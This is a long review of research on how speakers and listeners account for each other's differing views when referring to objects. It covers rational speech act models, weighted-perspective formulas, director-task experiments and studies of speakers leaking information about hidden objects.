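The listener's sum contains the term P(words | target, view), which requires a theory of how speakers choose their words. The *rational speech act* model provides one. Hawkins and colleagues set it out in three layers, where *t* is a target and *u* an utterance:

- The literal listener knows only what the words mean: L₀(*t* | *u*) ∝ P(*t*) if *u* is true of *t*, and 0 otherwise.
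- The speaker chooses words with that listener in mind: S₁(*u* | *t*) ∝ exp(*α* log L₀(*t* | *u*) − cost(*u*)). The larger *α* is, the more reliably the speaker picks the most useful utterance.
- The pragmatic listener works back from the speaker's choice: L₁(*t* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *t*) × P(*t*).

A small game from Vogel and colleagues shows the effect. Of three people, the first has only a moustache, the second has a moustache and glasses, and the third has glasses and a hat. The speaker can say just one word, "moustache", "glasses" or "hat", to tell the listener which person they mean. Taken literally, "glasses" fits both the second and third people. But a speaker who meant the third could have said "hat", which fits no one else, so "glasses" probably means the second. With *α* = 1 and no penalty for using any word, a speaker who means the third person says "hat" two-thirds of the time,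 and a listener who hears "glasses" gives the second person a probability of 0.6. With *α* = 5, that probability rises to 0.94. In Vogel and colleagues' version, the speaker always picks the best word, so the listener is certain that "glasses" means the second person.

The same reasoning applies to the blocks. A speaker who can see over the partition and wants the 8 cm block can foresee that the listener will probably take "the largest block" to mean the 6 cm one, and so might say "the largest of the three" instead. If speakers with a full view avoid the shorter phrase half the time, the second product in the listener's sum falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The probability that "the largest block" means the 6 cm block is then 0.35/0.40, or about 0.88.

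### Dividing the work

Hawkins and colleagues extended this model to a grid with covered cells. Their perspective-taking speaker considers each object *h* that might be behind a cover and averages over the possibilities. If C is the set of objects both partners can see, the value of an utterance is

U(*u*) = Σ P(*h*) log L₀(*t* | *u*, C and *h*) − cost(*u*)

An egocentric speaker leaves out *h* and considers only C. Hawkins and colleagues combine the egocentric and perspective-taking values, giving the perspective-taking one a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Listeners also have a weight. With a weight of 1, they never choose an object the speaker cannot see, and with a weight of 0, they choose it half the time if it fits the words as well as the target does.

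How much weight each partner should give the other's perspective depends on how much weight the other gives theirs. A speaker who expects the listener to do all the perspective-taking gains nothing by adding detail. But if the listener is egocentric, each added feature helps by ruling out more of the objects that could be behind the covers. Neither partner knows how much effort the other will make, so each averages over the possibilities.

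If perspective-taking took no effort, both partners should do as much of it as possible. To account for the effort, Hawkins and colleagues subtract *βw* from the expected chance of success, where *w* is the weight a partner gives to perspective-taking. They simulated objects that varied in shape, colour and texture, with one hidden object that was equally likely to be of any kind. At *β* = 0.1, the best weight was 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener.

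As the weight rises, the simulated speaker switches from "the square" to "the blue square" at 0.235, and to "the blue checked square" at 0.325. The chance of success jumps at each switch and stays level in between, while the effort keeps rising. The best weight is therefore just past a switch, and the speaker's result of 0.33 is just past the second.

These numbers do not show that people's weights are optimal, because Hawkins and colleagues chose *β* rather than measuring it, and a different value would give different weights. The model also predicts that a listener whose partner says less than expected should gradually do more perspective-taking. This prediction is easier to test, and Hawkins and colleagues went on to test it with people.

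Artificial agents can divide the work too. In *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) had one program teach another to place blocks next to each other. The blocks were plain red, plain blue and striped blue, and an instruction could mention only one feature of each. "Put blue next to red" could therefore mean either blue block. Both programs knew about all three blocks, so the ambiguity came from shared features, not different views.

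A careful teacher used only instructions that fit a single goal. An adaptive learner restated each instruction in other words, and when the teacher took the restatement to mean a different goal, the learner became less likely to use those words for that goal. Either a careful teacher or an adaptive learner sped up learning, and the two together worked best. Some teachers preferred to mention colour and others texture, and their instructions were clear only to a partner who knew their preference. Adaptive learners picked up the preference and did almost as well as with a careful teacher, while learners that took instructions literally did not benefit.

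### Weighting two views at once

Heller, Parisien and Stevenson proposed in 2016 that listeners use their own view and the common ground at the same time. In their model, which Mozuraitis and colleagues restate, the probability of a target given the words is

*a* × P(words | target, own view) × P(target | own view) + (1 − *a*) × P(words | target, common ground) × P(target | common ground)

The weight *a* is the influence of the listener's own view. The formula has the same structure as the sum over possible views, but the weights mean something different. In the sum, 0.7 was the listener's estimate of the probability that the speaker could not see the 8 cm block. In Heller and colleagues' model, the listener may know what the speaker sees and still be swayed by her own view. If she knows that the partition hides the 8 cm block and *a* is 0.3, the formula again gives the 6 cm block a probability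 of 0.78, whereas an ideal listener with that knowledge would give it 1. The same behaviour can therefore come from reasonable doubt about what the speaker sees or from partial egocentrism, and an experimenter can tell which only by making sure that the listener knows the speaker's view.

Mozuraitis and colleagues applied the idea to speakers and found that they only partly allowed for their partner's ignorance. In one condition, the speaker knew that an object shaped like a Lego block was really a crayon, but the partner had not seen what it did. When speakers had to identify an ordinary crayon beside it, 65% of their descriptions included a distinguishing detail, such as its size or position. The figure was 92% when both partners knew about the disguised crayon, and 26% when an unrelated object took its place.

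Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller (2020), in *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication*, estimated the weights for 76 pairs who took turns telling each other which object to click on. Speakers mentioned size 98% of the time when both partners could see a second object of the same kind but a different size, 66% when only the speaker could see it, and 8% when there was no such object. Solving 0.66 = *a* × 0.98 + (1 − *a*) × 0.08 gives speakers a weight of 0.64 on their own view. For listeners, Ryskin and colleagues estimated 0.27 from eye movements.

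The listeners' figure is less secure because it depends on assuming that the share of trials on which people look at an object equals the probability they give it. A weight of 0.64 also explained nearly as much of the variation in the eye movements as 0.27 did (50% against 55%), although a statistical comparison strongly favoured the lower weight.

In Hawkins and colleagues' simulation, the best weights on one's own view are 0.67 for speakers and 0.45 for listeners, so speakers rely on their own view more than listeners do, as in Ryskin and colleagues' study. This agreement is suggestive at best, because the simulated speaker had to allow for an object that only the listener could see, while Ryskin and colleagues' speakers had to disregard one that only they could see.

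### The regress of mutual knowledge

All these models limit how far the partners reason about each other. The rational speech act model ends with a literal listener who does not reason about anyone, and DialogBot assumes that its partner does not model it. Clark and Marshall showed why this limit matters. They start from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer's definition of *mutual knowledge*, which requires Ann and Bob each to know a fact, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. A reference can fail even when many of these layers hold, as with the corrected film listing, yet nobody has time to check them all.

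One solution is to check only the first few layers, which Clark and Marshall call a *truncation heuristic*. This should seldom fail, because if four layers hold, the rest probably do too. But they doubt that people normally work this way. In one study they cite, at most half of twelve-year-olds could describe cartoons in which two people think about each other's thoughts, but children of six to eight already seem to use phrases such as "the dog" correctly much of the time.

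Clark and Marshall prefer *copresence heuristics*, which derive every layer of mutual knowledge from one basis, such as Ann and Bob seeing each other look at the candle. Both partners must have reason to believe that the basis holds, it must indicate to each that the other has reason to believe so, and it must indicate the fact in question to both.

Common ground can rest on several kinds of evidence. If the speaker and the listener walk around the table together before sitting down, they see all three blocks in each other's presence and only have to assume that both remember them. If the listener says, "There's a bigger one on my side", the block becomes part of their common ground, provided the speaker hears and understands her. Partners who belong to the same community can also assume that they both know general facts, such as that candles have wicks. The weaker the evidence, the more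 the partners must assume about each other's attention, memory or understanding.

Common ground does not include the hidden objects that the speaker has to average over. Heller and Brown-Schmidt (2023), in *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication*, agree with Hawkins and colleagues that earlier theories neglected what only the partner knows. They propose that people keep separate representations of themselves and their partner, and continuously compare them to find similarities and differences.

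### What the models take for granted

The listener's answer depended heavily on the 0.7, but the formula does not explain where that number comes from. A listener might base it on the height of the partition, where the speaker is looking or earlier instructions. For convenience, Hawkins and colleagues treated every kind of hidden object as equally likely. *How young children integrate information sources to infer the meaning of words* acknowledges a similar gap. In its model, common ground makes some objects more likely referents from the start, but the model does not explain how the listener comes to expect this, and it does not distinguish common ground from anything else that makes an object stand out. Ryskin and colleagues also leave open how people set the weights on the two views.

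A good fit also does not show that people do the calculation. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, dispute the view that the mind performs near-optimal probabilistic inference, including when it interprets language. Simpler processes might produce some of the same behaviour. Heller and Brown-Schmidt describe a proposal by William Horton and Richard Gerrig that a partner's presence automatically brings back memories of what the two have shared. A speaker could then choose suitable words without recording what is mutual knowledge.

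DialogBot calculates its partner's likely beliefs because its programmers wrote that calculation. A vision-language model that chooses the 6 cm block might have done something like the sum over views, or it might have learned to ignore anything behind a partition. Varying the chance that the speaker can see over the partition could distinguish these explanations. If the chance that the speaker cannot see the 8 cm block is only 0.2, the ideal listener moves that block, while a system that ignores everything behind partitions still moves the 6 cm one.

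## Experiments on listeners who see more than the speaker

If a listener knows that the speaker cannot see the largest block, she should never move it when the speaker asks for "the largest block". Psychologists use the *director task* to test whether people meet this standard. The listener follows the speaker's instructions and can see at least one object that the speaker cannot, called a *listener-private object*. The grid with three candles is a well-known version of the task. A listener makes an *egocentric choice* if she chooses a listener-private object because it fits the words from her own view, although a different object fits them from the speaker's view.

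Listeners make egocentric choices on a fifth or more of the trials in some versions of the task and on almost none in others. Some researchers think that listeners start from their own view and then correct for the speaker's. Others think that listeners use the speaker's view from the first word, and that certain experiments mislead them.

### The grid, the covers and the critical instruction

Keysar and colleagues used a grid of sixteen slots, with covers on the director's side blocking two to four of them. The director's photograph of the final arrangement showed the same slots blocked, so the game clearly involved only the objects that both people could see. The director and listener also swapped roles for a practice round, to make sure the listener understood what a director can and cannot see.

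In each trial, one critical instruction picked out one object in the director's view and a different one in the listener's. In the trial with candles, the director said, "Now put the small candle above it." In the control version, the experimenters replaced the smallest candle, which was hidden from the director, with a toy monkey. The words, the covers and the intended candle stayed the same, but no hidden object now fitted "the small candle". If listeners were slower or made more mistakes with the candle than with the monkey, the cause had to be a hidden object that fitted the words.

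A small camera on a headband tracked where the listener looked. People usually look at an object just before they reach for it, so their gaze shows which objects they are considering. From the words "small candle" onward, the experimenters counted each time the listener looked at a slot for at least a tenth of a second.

### Looks, delays and wrong reaches

Keysar and colleagues ran the task twice. Each cell in the table below gives the result when the object only the listener could see matched the instruction, followed by the result in the control version.

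| | First experiment (20 listeners) | Second experiment (40 listeners) |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the private object per trial | 1.01 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.33 |
| Total time spent looking at it | 420 / 178 ms | 452 / 106 ms |
| Median time until the last look at the intended object before reaching | 2,767 / 2,067 ms | 3,300 / 2,600 ms |
| Trials with a reach for the private object | 23% / none | 20% / one trial |
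| Trials in which the listener took hold of it | 17% | 15% |

In the first experiment, listeners looked at the candle hidden from the speaker an average of 584 milliseconds before they looked at the intended one. When they reached for the wrong object, they caught the mistake and drew back about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, they picked it up and moved it.

The second experiment made it unlikely that some of these choices were reasonable guesses by listeners unsure which slots the director could see. The covers stayed in place throughout, and the listeners themselves put the private objects behind the covers before each trial. They still reached for those objects on a fifth of the trials.

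These listeners remembered the covers. In the five seconds before the critical instruction, they looked at shared objects more than three times as often as at private ones, as if they expected the director to mention a shared one. But when they heard "the small candle", they searched both the shared and the private objects.

Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners sometimes interpret words from their own view, then use what they know about the speaker's view to correct the interpretation. They acknowledged that a milder account would also fit, in which knowing the speaker's view might make objects only the listener can see less likely candidates without ruling them out. They also suggested that the habit of starting from one's own view could persist because it takes little effort, speakers usually choose words that suit their listeners, and partners can correct many of the remaining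 mistakes.

In 2003 Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr published another version, in which the private object lay in a bag. The director might ask for "the tape", meaning a cassette, when the private object was a roll of sticky tape. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) reports that listeners tried to move the private object on 30% of the critical trials and never in the control version. It also reports that 71% of listeners did so at least once in four trials and 46% at least twice.

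The 71% of listeners who made at least one mistake is close to what a 30% error rate would produce. If every listener had a 30% chance of a mistake on each of four trials, 76% would make at least one, and 35% at least two. In fact, 46% made at least two, which suggests that some listeners made egocentric choices repeatedly while others rarely did.

In a second experiment in the 2003 paper, the director had a false belief about the private object instead of no knowledge of it. Barr, Sirniö and colleagues (2025) write in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension* that listeners made errors in both conditions, with no sign of a difference between them.

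### How soon listeners use the speaker's view

A wrong reach shows that a listener failed to use the speaker's view in time, but not when she first took it into account. Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell examined this timing in 2003 with instructions such as "put the blue circle above the red triangle". Either both partners could see two red triangles, or one of the two was visible only to the listener. According to *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference* (Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus, 2008), listeners looked equally often at the two triangles when both were shared, but when one was private, they favoured the shared triangle from the earliest moments and chose it faster. The private triangle still attracted more looks than an unrelated private object, so the speaker's view had an early effect but did not eliminate competition from the private triangle.

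Nadig and Sedivy (2002), in *Evidence of Perspective-Taking Constraints in Children's On-Line Reference Resolution*, found a similar effect in children aged five and six. They used the same kind of comparison, between scenes where the child and the speaker could both see two candidate objects and scenes where only the child could see one of them. The children were sensitive to which objects the speaker could also see. In a separate task, when the children were the speakers, they also took their partner's view into account.

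Keysar, Lin and Barr replied that such results are consistent with a listener who begins with her own view and considers the speaker's only when something seems wrong. "The red triangle" fits two objects in her view, which they argued is odd enough to make her stop and think about the speaker.

To rule this out, Heller and colleagues used instructions that were unambiguous for everyone. A listener might see a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box, and hear "pick up the big duck". Listeners who hear "big" expect the speaker to mean the bigger member of a pair. If the ducks are the only such pair, listeners can look at the big duck before they hear "duck". If the boxes form a second pair, listeners have to wait for the noun.

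In the critical arrangement, only the listener could see the small box. She therefore saw two pairs, the ducks and the boxes, while the speaker saw only the pair of ducks. A listener who went by her own view would have to wait for the noun, but one who used the speaker's view could look at the big duck as soon as she heard "big".

| Display | Pairs the speaker sees | Pairs the listener sees | When listeners favoured the big duck |
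|---|---|---|---|
| Soap in place of the small box, all shared | One | One | During "big" |
| Soap in place of the small box, soap private | One | One | During "big" |
| Two pairs, all shared | Two | Two | After the noun began |
| Two pairs, small box private | One | Two | During "big" |

The noun began 320 milliseconds after the adjective, on average. When the speaker could see both pairs, listeners' looks at the duck started to fall behind those in the other displays 200 to 300 milliseconds after the start of "big". They did not fall behind when only the listener could see the small box. People need 150 to 200 milliseconds to plan and begin an eye movement, so the listeners must have used the speaker's view almost at once. Listeners reached for the wrong object only once in the experiment.

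Only 16 people took part, but the main comparison, between a shared and a private small box, was statistically strong. Heller and colleagues also argued that listeners stayed aware of the private object instead of blocking it out, because they looked at it more when it formed a pair with another object. The evidence for this is weaker, since the test statistic was 4.02 and a two-sided test at the usual 5% level would require 4.54.

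Barr proposed another reading of the early effects in a 2008 paper subtitled "Listeners anticipate but do not integrate common ground". Anticipating means expecting the speaker to mention a shared object and looking at shared objects in advance, as the listeners did before the critical instruction in Keysar and colleagues' second experiment. Integrating would mean that a word such as "candle" draws less attention to a private candle than to a shared one, which Barr denied. If Barr is right, a listener may look mostly at shared objects early on because she was already looking at them, while the word draws her towards a private object as strongly as towards a shared one.

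A head start of this kind does not easily explain the duck experiment. Heller and colleagues found no difference between the four displays in the share of looks at the duck before the adjective could have had any effect. The experiment shows that people rapidly use the speaker's view to interpret "big". But the instruction never named the private object on the critical trials, so the experiment leaves open whether people can ignore a private object that the words describe.

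Barr and colleagues later found that this rapid use of "big" and "small" is easily disrupted. In their experiments, the speaker and the listener looked at the same screen, but one object changed while the speaker was looking away. Suppose the screen showed a large A, a small A, a large B and a small C. After the speaker planned to say "the large A" and turned away, the small C became a small B. The speaker then knew of one pair of matching letters, while the listener saw two. The experimenters could also reverse the change, so that the speaker knew of two pairs and the listener saw one.

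The leading theories make different predictions here:

- If listeners rely on common ground, they should find the large A early whenever the speaker knew of only one pair.
- If they rely on their own view, they should find it early whenever they themselves see only one pair.
- If they combine the two views, as in the weighted formula that Heller, Parisien and Stevenson proposed, their speed should be intermediate when the views disagree.

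The 32 listeners found the target early only when both views contained a single pair. They were slower when the views disagreed than when both views contained two pairs, even though the latter should have been the hardest case. A second experiment with pictures of everyday objects showed the same pattern. Barr and colleagues suggest that listeners who notice a conflict may stop guessing ahead and wait for the noun, or that they may struggle to hold two incompatible views in mind.

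The critical case, with one pair for the speaker and two for the listener, is the same as in the duck experiment, yet it produced the opposite result. One difference is that the speaker in the duck experiment could not see one of the objects, whereas the speaker at the screen believed that a different object was there. People may find it easier to ignore an object than to replace it with the one the speaker has in mind. In either case they usually choose the right object, and at the screen they did so on 99.6% of the critical trials. A delay of a few tenths of a second is therefore little guide to whether a listener will follow an instruction correctly.

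### When the private object fits the words best

Heller and colleagues attributed the conflicting results more to the objects than to the timing. In Keysar and colleagues' arrays, the private object always fitted the words better than the intended one. Someone who sees three candles would hardly call the middle-sized one "the small candle". How well an object fits the words is usually one of the best clues to what a speaker means, but in these arrays it pointed to the wrong object.

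| Instruction | Listener-private object | How it fits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The small candle" | A smaller candle | Better than the intended candle | Wrong reaches on about a fifth of trials |
| "The red triangle" | Another red triangle | Equally well | An early preference for the shared triangle, with some interference |
| "The big duck" | A small box | Not at all | No delay |

The experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison alone cannot prove the point. Hawkins and Goodman provide more direct evidence. They ran the 2003 task online with eight sets of objects and pairs of ordinary participants. In the first experiment, directors had to send the original wording for the critical instructions, and the 14 listeners included in the analysis tried to move the private object on 43% of trials. In the second, directors wrote their own instructions, and 28 listeners did so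 on 24% of trials.

The candles account for part of the drop in errors. With the scripted phrase "the small candle", 6 of 10 listeners chose the private candle. When the directors chose the words, only 1 of 13 did. For "the bottom block", the figures were 5 of 8 and 1 of 15. Twenty judges rated how well the descriptions fitted each object. Across both experiments, the difference in fit between the intended and the private object accounted for about half the variation in error rates.

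Hawkins and Goodman conclude that listeners' apparent failures reflect good reasoning about speakers. Both partners know about the covers, so the listener expects a careful speaker to be precise. If the speaker just says "the small candle", the listener takes the phrase literally and picks the smallest candle.

This explains why listeners might rely on fit more than usual, but the wrong choice is still wrong. If the listener is certain that the director does not know about the smallest candle, it cannot be the referent, however precise she expects the wording to be. Her expectation matters only if she has some doubt about what the director knows, or fails to apply what she knows. Every participant in Hawkins and Goodman's study had passed a quiz on which objects only the listener could see.

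Fit matters especially for "the largest block". If a block that only the listener can see changes what the phrase refers to, that block always fits the phrase better than the one the speaker means. The listener is then in the same position as those who heard "the small candle", whose error rates were high.

### Age, attention and memory load

Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer (2014) note that suitable tests still reveal egocentric errors in adults, even though most children can reason correctly about another person's false belief by the age of six. Adults therefore make these errors despite understanding that other people can lack information. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others know and want *theory of mind*, and they distinguish having it from using it at the right moment.

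Keysar's group has argued that people differ mainly in how well they correct an egocentric first interpretation. Nicholas Epley, Carey Morewedge and Keysar tested children and adults in 2004 and concluded that both start out equally egocentric but adults are better at correcting themselves. Shali Wu and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about culture in 2013. Chinese participants had shown more sensitivity to the speaker's perspective than American ones, and Wu and colleagues attributed this to better correction.

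To locate the difficulty, Apperly, Carroll and colleagues (2010), in *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?*, compared listeners who followed a director with listeners who instead followed an arbitrary rule to ignore certain slots. Both groups had to exclude private objects, but those with the director made more errors. In two other experiments, switching between perspectives did not make listeners' egocentric errors more frequent. Apperly and colleagues concluded that people switch perspectives easily but are inefficient at using what another person knows to interpret that person's words.

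Iroise Dumontheil, Ian Apperly and Sarah-Jayne Blakemore used the same comparison in 2010 to study development. Adolescents made more errors than adults when following a director, but older adolescents did as well as adults when following the rule. General improvements in attention or self-control would presumably have helped with both tasks, so something specific to using another person's view seems to develop late.

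In 2010, two experiments by Lin, Keysar and Epley suggested that people need effortful attention to use theory of mind when they interpret behaviour. James Cane, Heather Ferguson and Apperly later had listeners hold information in memory during a reference task. With a reward for speed and accuracy, listeners used the speaker's view before they heard the noun, but only under a light memory load. Without the reward, they used it later, and the load made no difference. Listeners therefore seem to use the speaker's view early only when they have both a reason and enough spare capacity to do so.

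### Ignoring a slot or thinking about a person

A listener can avoid every egocentric choice by ignoring the slots that have covers, without thinking about the director. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, argues that good performance may therefore show selective attention rather than theory of mind. For the same reason, a mistake may show only a lapse of attention.

Rubio-Fernández also objects that the task requires listeners to ignore the fact that people know about more than they can currently see. A visitor can ask for a book she noticed on your desk last week, even if your monitor now blocks her view of it. In the grid task, however, listeners have to assume that the director cannot talk about anything the director cannot see.

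In Rubio-Fernández's experiment, 21 pairs of students played a game in which each partner saw a grid of four cells on a screen. One cell in each grid was grey, and both players knew that the director's grey cell was empty while the follower's contained a picture. Halfway through, the experimenter secretly moved the director's grey cell so that the director could see the follower's private picture. Directors who saw two fish now said "the orange fish". A follower who believed that the director saw only one fish might wonder why the director mentioned its colour.

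All 21 followers chose correctly every time. Afterwards, 16 said they had suspected that the director could sometimes see what was in the grey cell, and they gave examples. One had noticed the extra detail but thought the director was just being helpful. The other four had noticed nothing unusual and said they had tried to ignore the grey cell. These four chose as accurately as the suspicious followers, although they had paid less attention to what the director knew.

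The suspicion that the director can see the grey cell is reasonable. Suppose a follower is at first 90% sure that the director cannot see it. Suppose also that directors who see one fish mention its colour 30% of the time, while those who see two always do. After one mention of colour, the follower should be 73% sure, after two 45%, and after three only 20%. If she instead thinks that directors who see one fish mention its colour 80% of the time, she should still be 65% sure after seven mentions. The follower who found the director helpful may have reasoned this way.

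Eye movements fit this account too. The suspicious followers looked at the grey cell less as the first half went on, then more again towards the end of the second. These later looks probably came from followers checking what the director knew, though standard scoring would treat them as interference from the follower's own view. The study had too few unsuspicious followers to compare their eye movements reliably.

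Listeners did worse with the director than with an arbitrary rule, which counts against the idea that the director task only tests selective attention. If they were merely ignoring certain slots in both conditions, they should have done equally well. Idit Santiesteban and colleagues replied in 2015 that a rule about dark slots directly marks what to ignore, whereas with a director, the listener has to work out the spatial relation between the viewer and each object. They replaced the director with a picture of a camera, and adults with and without autism performed about as well with the camera as with a human figure. The extra difficulty with the director may therefore come from working out lines of sight rather than from thinking about a mind.

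Rubio-Fernández points out that the "director" in the rule and camera experiments was a still figure on a computer screen, so participants had to pretend that it knew or did not know things. Neither the figure nor the camera actually had a mind. These studies show that following a pictured director is harder than following a rule, but they are a poor guide to how often people consider what a live partner knows.

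In 2026, Seghi, Friedrich and colleagues, in *A Dual-Route RSA Model of Pragmatic Inference*, proposed that listeners use both methods. Their model of a listener who takes the speaker's perspective has the form

P(target | words) = (1 − ρ) × P(target | words, shared objects only) + ρ × P(target | words, reasoning about the speaker)

On the first route, the listener discards private objects and takes the words literally. On the second, the listener works out the target and the speaker's blind spot together, by asking which combination would lead a cooperative speaker to choose these words. The weight ρ is the listener's tendency to use the second route, and it depends on the person and their recent experience. Both routes begin from the speaker's view, so the formula describes two ways of choosing correctly and does not explain egocentric choices.

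Seghi and colleagues designed two experiments to tell the routes apart. Each has 25 training trials followed by 20 test trials, in blocks of five. During training, one group sees which cell the speaker cannot see, while the other must infer it from what the speaker says. Both groups then take the same test, with the speaker's blind spot marked in grey. In two trials of each test block, the speaker mentions a colour that would be needed only if the speaker could see the object in the grey cell. Seghi and colleagues predict that if the second group has learned to reason about the speaker, its members will become suspicious more often and respond more slowly on those trials. They expect both groups to choose the same objects, so the design does not rely on accuracy to test this prediction.

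### From the grid to ordinary instructions

The director task shows that a listener can know what the speaker cannot see, hear a correct instruction and still act on the wrong object. The control trials make this conclusion secure, because the errors almost vanish when the object hidden from the speaker no longer fits the words. Rubio-Fernández recalls that adults made virtually no errors in a version from the 1970s, in which they sat on opposite sides of a screen and arranged drawings.

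The error rates do not carry over to everyday life, because experimenters chose objects and words that would conflict, and in most of these studies the speaker could not rephrase. When Hawkins and Goodman left out the two sets of objects that listeners found hardest, two hairbrushes and two erasers, the error rate when speakers chose their own words fell from 24% to 10%. Even this figure comes from critical trials, which always included a tempting object that only the listener could see. To estimate how often ordinary instructions go wrong, one would also need to know how often such objects occur and how often speakers' descriptions fit them.

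Some features of the task probably make listeners do better than they would elsewhere. The experimenters explain the covers, which rarely change during an instruction. Someone in a kitchen or a warehouse may have to work out from a partner's position what that partner can see, and may not think to do so. The task also gives the listener every fact she needs, so it cannot show what she would do if the speaker meant a block she could not see.

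A correct choice at the grid is also weak evidence that the listener, human or AI, would cope with a new situation. A listener who simply ignores covered slots will go wrong if the speaker saw an object before it was covered or learned of it from someone else. Rubio-Fernández's suspicious followers could have adapted to such a change because they kept track of what the director seemed to know.

Experiments with covers test only whether listeners can work out *what* the speaker sees (level-1 perspective-taking). Ryskin (2014) found that listeners have some difficulty when instructions depend on how the scene looks from the speaker's position, but they adapt quickly enough to use the speaker's viewpoint while they are still listening.

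## Experiments on speakers whose listener may see other objects

In most experiments on listeners, the instructions came from a script. Speakers who choose their own words have to allow for differences in view themselves. Some see a *speaker-private object*, which the listener cannot see, and let it influence their description when they should ignore it. Others know that the listener may see more than they do, and must decide how much detail to add in case an object they cannot see also fits their description.

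### Words that give away a hidden object

Suppose a speaker sees a big triangle and a small one, and the listener sees only the big one. "The triangle" is enough for the listener, but it fits two objects in the speaker's view, so the speaker may say "the big triangle". The listener will still find the right object, but can now guess that the speaker also sees a smaller triangle. Psychologists call this *leakage*, because the description reveals something only the speaker knew.

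Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, studied how speakers come to avoid ambiguity. According to the University of Edinburgh's course notes *Pragmatics > Common Ground*, participants described an object such as a big triangle, while a small triangle was visible either to both partners or only to the speaker. With unlimited time, speakers said "the big triangle" only when both partners could see both triangles. Under time pressure, their wording no longer depended on what the listener could see.

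Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers first plan a description without considering the listener, then screen it for anything the listener does not know, and that speakers in a hurry skip the screening. Keysar's group explains listeners' errors in much the same way, whereas in the weighted models speakers use both views at once. It is hard to tell the two accounts apart from average rates. Speakers who leak private information on only some trials, as Ryskin and colleagues' speakers did, may give some weight to each view every time, or their screening may work only some of the time.

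Leakage might just be carelessness about a harmless extra word. *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!* (Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira, 2006) tested whether speakers can stop it when they have a reason to. Before each description, the speaker hid one figure from the listener. Both partners earned points if the listener identified the target, and the listener could earn more by guessing the hidden figure. On half the trials, the experimenters told the speaker to keep the hidden figure secret. The hidden figure had the same shape as the target but a different size on critical trials, and a different shape on control trials.

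Speakers used a size word in about 10% of descriptions on critical trials and 0.9% on control trials. They seldom leaked information about the hidden figure, but when they mentioned size, it was nearly always because of that figure. Telling them to keep it secret made them leak more often.

Leakage can also send the listener to the wrong object. Suppose a speaker sees hearts of 2, 4 and 6 cm, the listener cannot see the 6 cm one, and the speaker wants the 4 cm one. If the speaker has just been thinking about the hidden heart, they may say "the small heart", and the listener will choose the 2 cm one. "The middle heart" fails too, but the listener will notice the problem because she sees only two hearts. In experiments in Wardlow Lane's dissertation, *Not saying what's on your mind*, leaking could make the listener fail, but speakers still leaked more when the private object was more prominent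 in their minds.

### Why trying to hide something can reveal it

The usual explanation comes from the psychologist Daniel Wegner's 1994 theory of *ironic processes*. It holds that controlling one's behaviour takes two mental processes, one that carries out the intended action and one that monitors for failures. To monitor for any mention of the big triangle, a speaker has to keep that triangle in mind. This makes the contrast between the two triangles more prominent, so the speaker thinks of the word "small" more readily.

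In *Salient in the mind, salient in prosody*, Kaland, Krahmer and Swerts (2011) repeated the experiment in Dutch with 42 speakers, and added colour contrasts and a condition in which nothing was hidden. The table shows the share of descriptions that mentioned the feature that distinguished the target from the contrasting figure.

| The contrasting figure | Size differs | Colour differs |
|---|---|---|
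| Visible to both partners | 65% | 78% |
| Hidden from the listener | 36% | 56% |
| Hidden, and the speaker must conceal it | 52% | 69% |

Speakers did adjust to the listener's view, since they used fewer of these words when the figure was hidden. Telling them to conceal the figure undid about half of that adjustment. This instruction had no significant effect on mentions of the other feature, such as colour when only size differed, so speakers were not saying more about everything.

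The increase was about as large when the hidden figure also had a different shape, for example when the speaker described a small diamond and the hidden figure was a big lightning flash. Saying "the small diamond" helps the listener guess a hidden flash much less than saying "the small triangle" helps them guess a hidden triangle. The instruction therefore seems to draw speakers' attention to whatever difference they have noticed, whether or not mentioning it would reveal much.

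Speakers may also have revealed the hidden figure through their pitch. When told to conceal it, they spoke the adjective at a higher pitch relative to the noun than when both partners could see the figure, and 13 people who rated the recordings heard the adjective as more prominent. Stressing the adjective, as in "the *small* triangle", suggests a contrast with something. But Kaland and colleagues did not analyse pitch when the figure was hidden and speakers had no instruction to conceal it, so the emphasis could come from the figure being hidden rather than from the attempt to conceal it.

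*Can you keep a secret?* (Liersch and Wardlow Lane, 2012) reports that speakers leaked the most information when they were both told to conceal it and offered money for doing so. *Not saying what's on your mind* reports the same result from a game between buyers and sellers, where keeping secrets should have been more familiar. It concludes that the best way to avoid mentioning something is to avoid thinking about it. If so, a speaker would do better to cover the private object than to try to ignore it.

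### Leakage or habit

Some people say "the blue triangle" whatever else is in view, so an extra adjective does not always come from the hidden object. Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2018) unintentionally showed how much this matters in *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*, which tested whether reminding speakers of the listener's view would reduce leakage. Each display had four figures, one hidden from the listener. Before each description, one group of speakers picked out the three figures the listener could see, another group picked out the four they themselves could see, and a third group did neither.

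| Speakers' task before describing | First experiment (90 pairs) | Second experiment (103 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 32% |
| Pick out what the listener sees | 45% | 28% |
| Pick out what they themselves see | 29% | 39% |

The percentages are the share of descriptions that mentioned the contrast with the hidden figure. None of the differences from the group without a task was statistically significant. The pattern was also not stable, since speakers who focused on their own view mentioned the contrast least often in the first experiment and most often in the second. In the second experiment, speakers moved cards on the table to show what the listener could see, and the experimenter confirmed their answer aloud. These speakers were almost certainly aware of the listener's view when they spoke, yet over a quarter of their descriptions mentioned the contrast.

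In the first experiment, though, 59 of the 90 speakers either mentioned the contrast on all forty trials or never used an adjective. A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that the typical speaker leaked on every other trial. Many speakers had apparently settled on a form of description that would always work, and stopped considering each display separately. Every display contained a contrast in size or colour, so Damen and colleagues could not measure how often the same speakers would have used size or colour adjectives without one.

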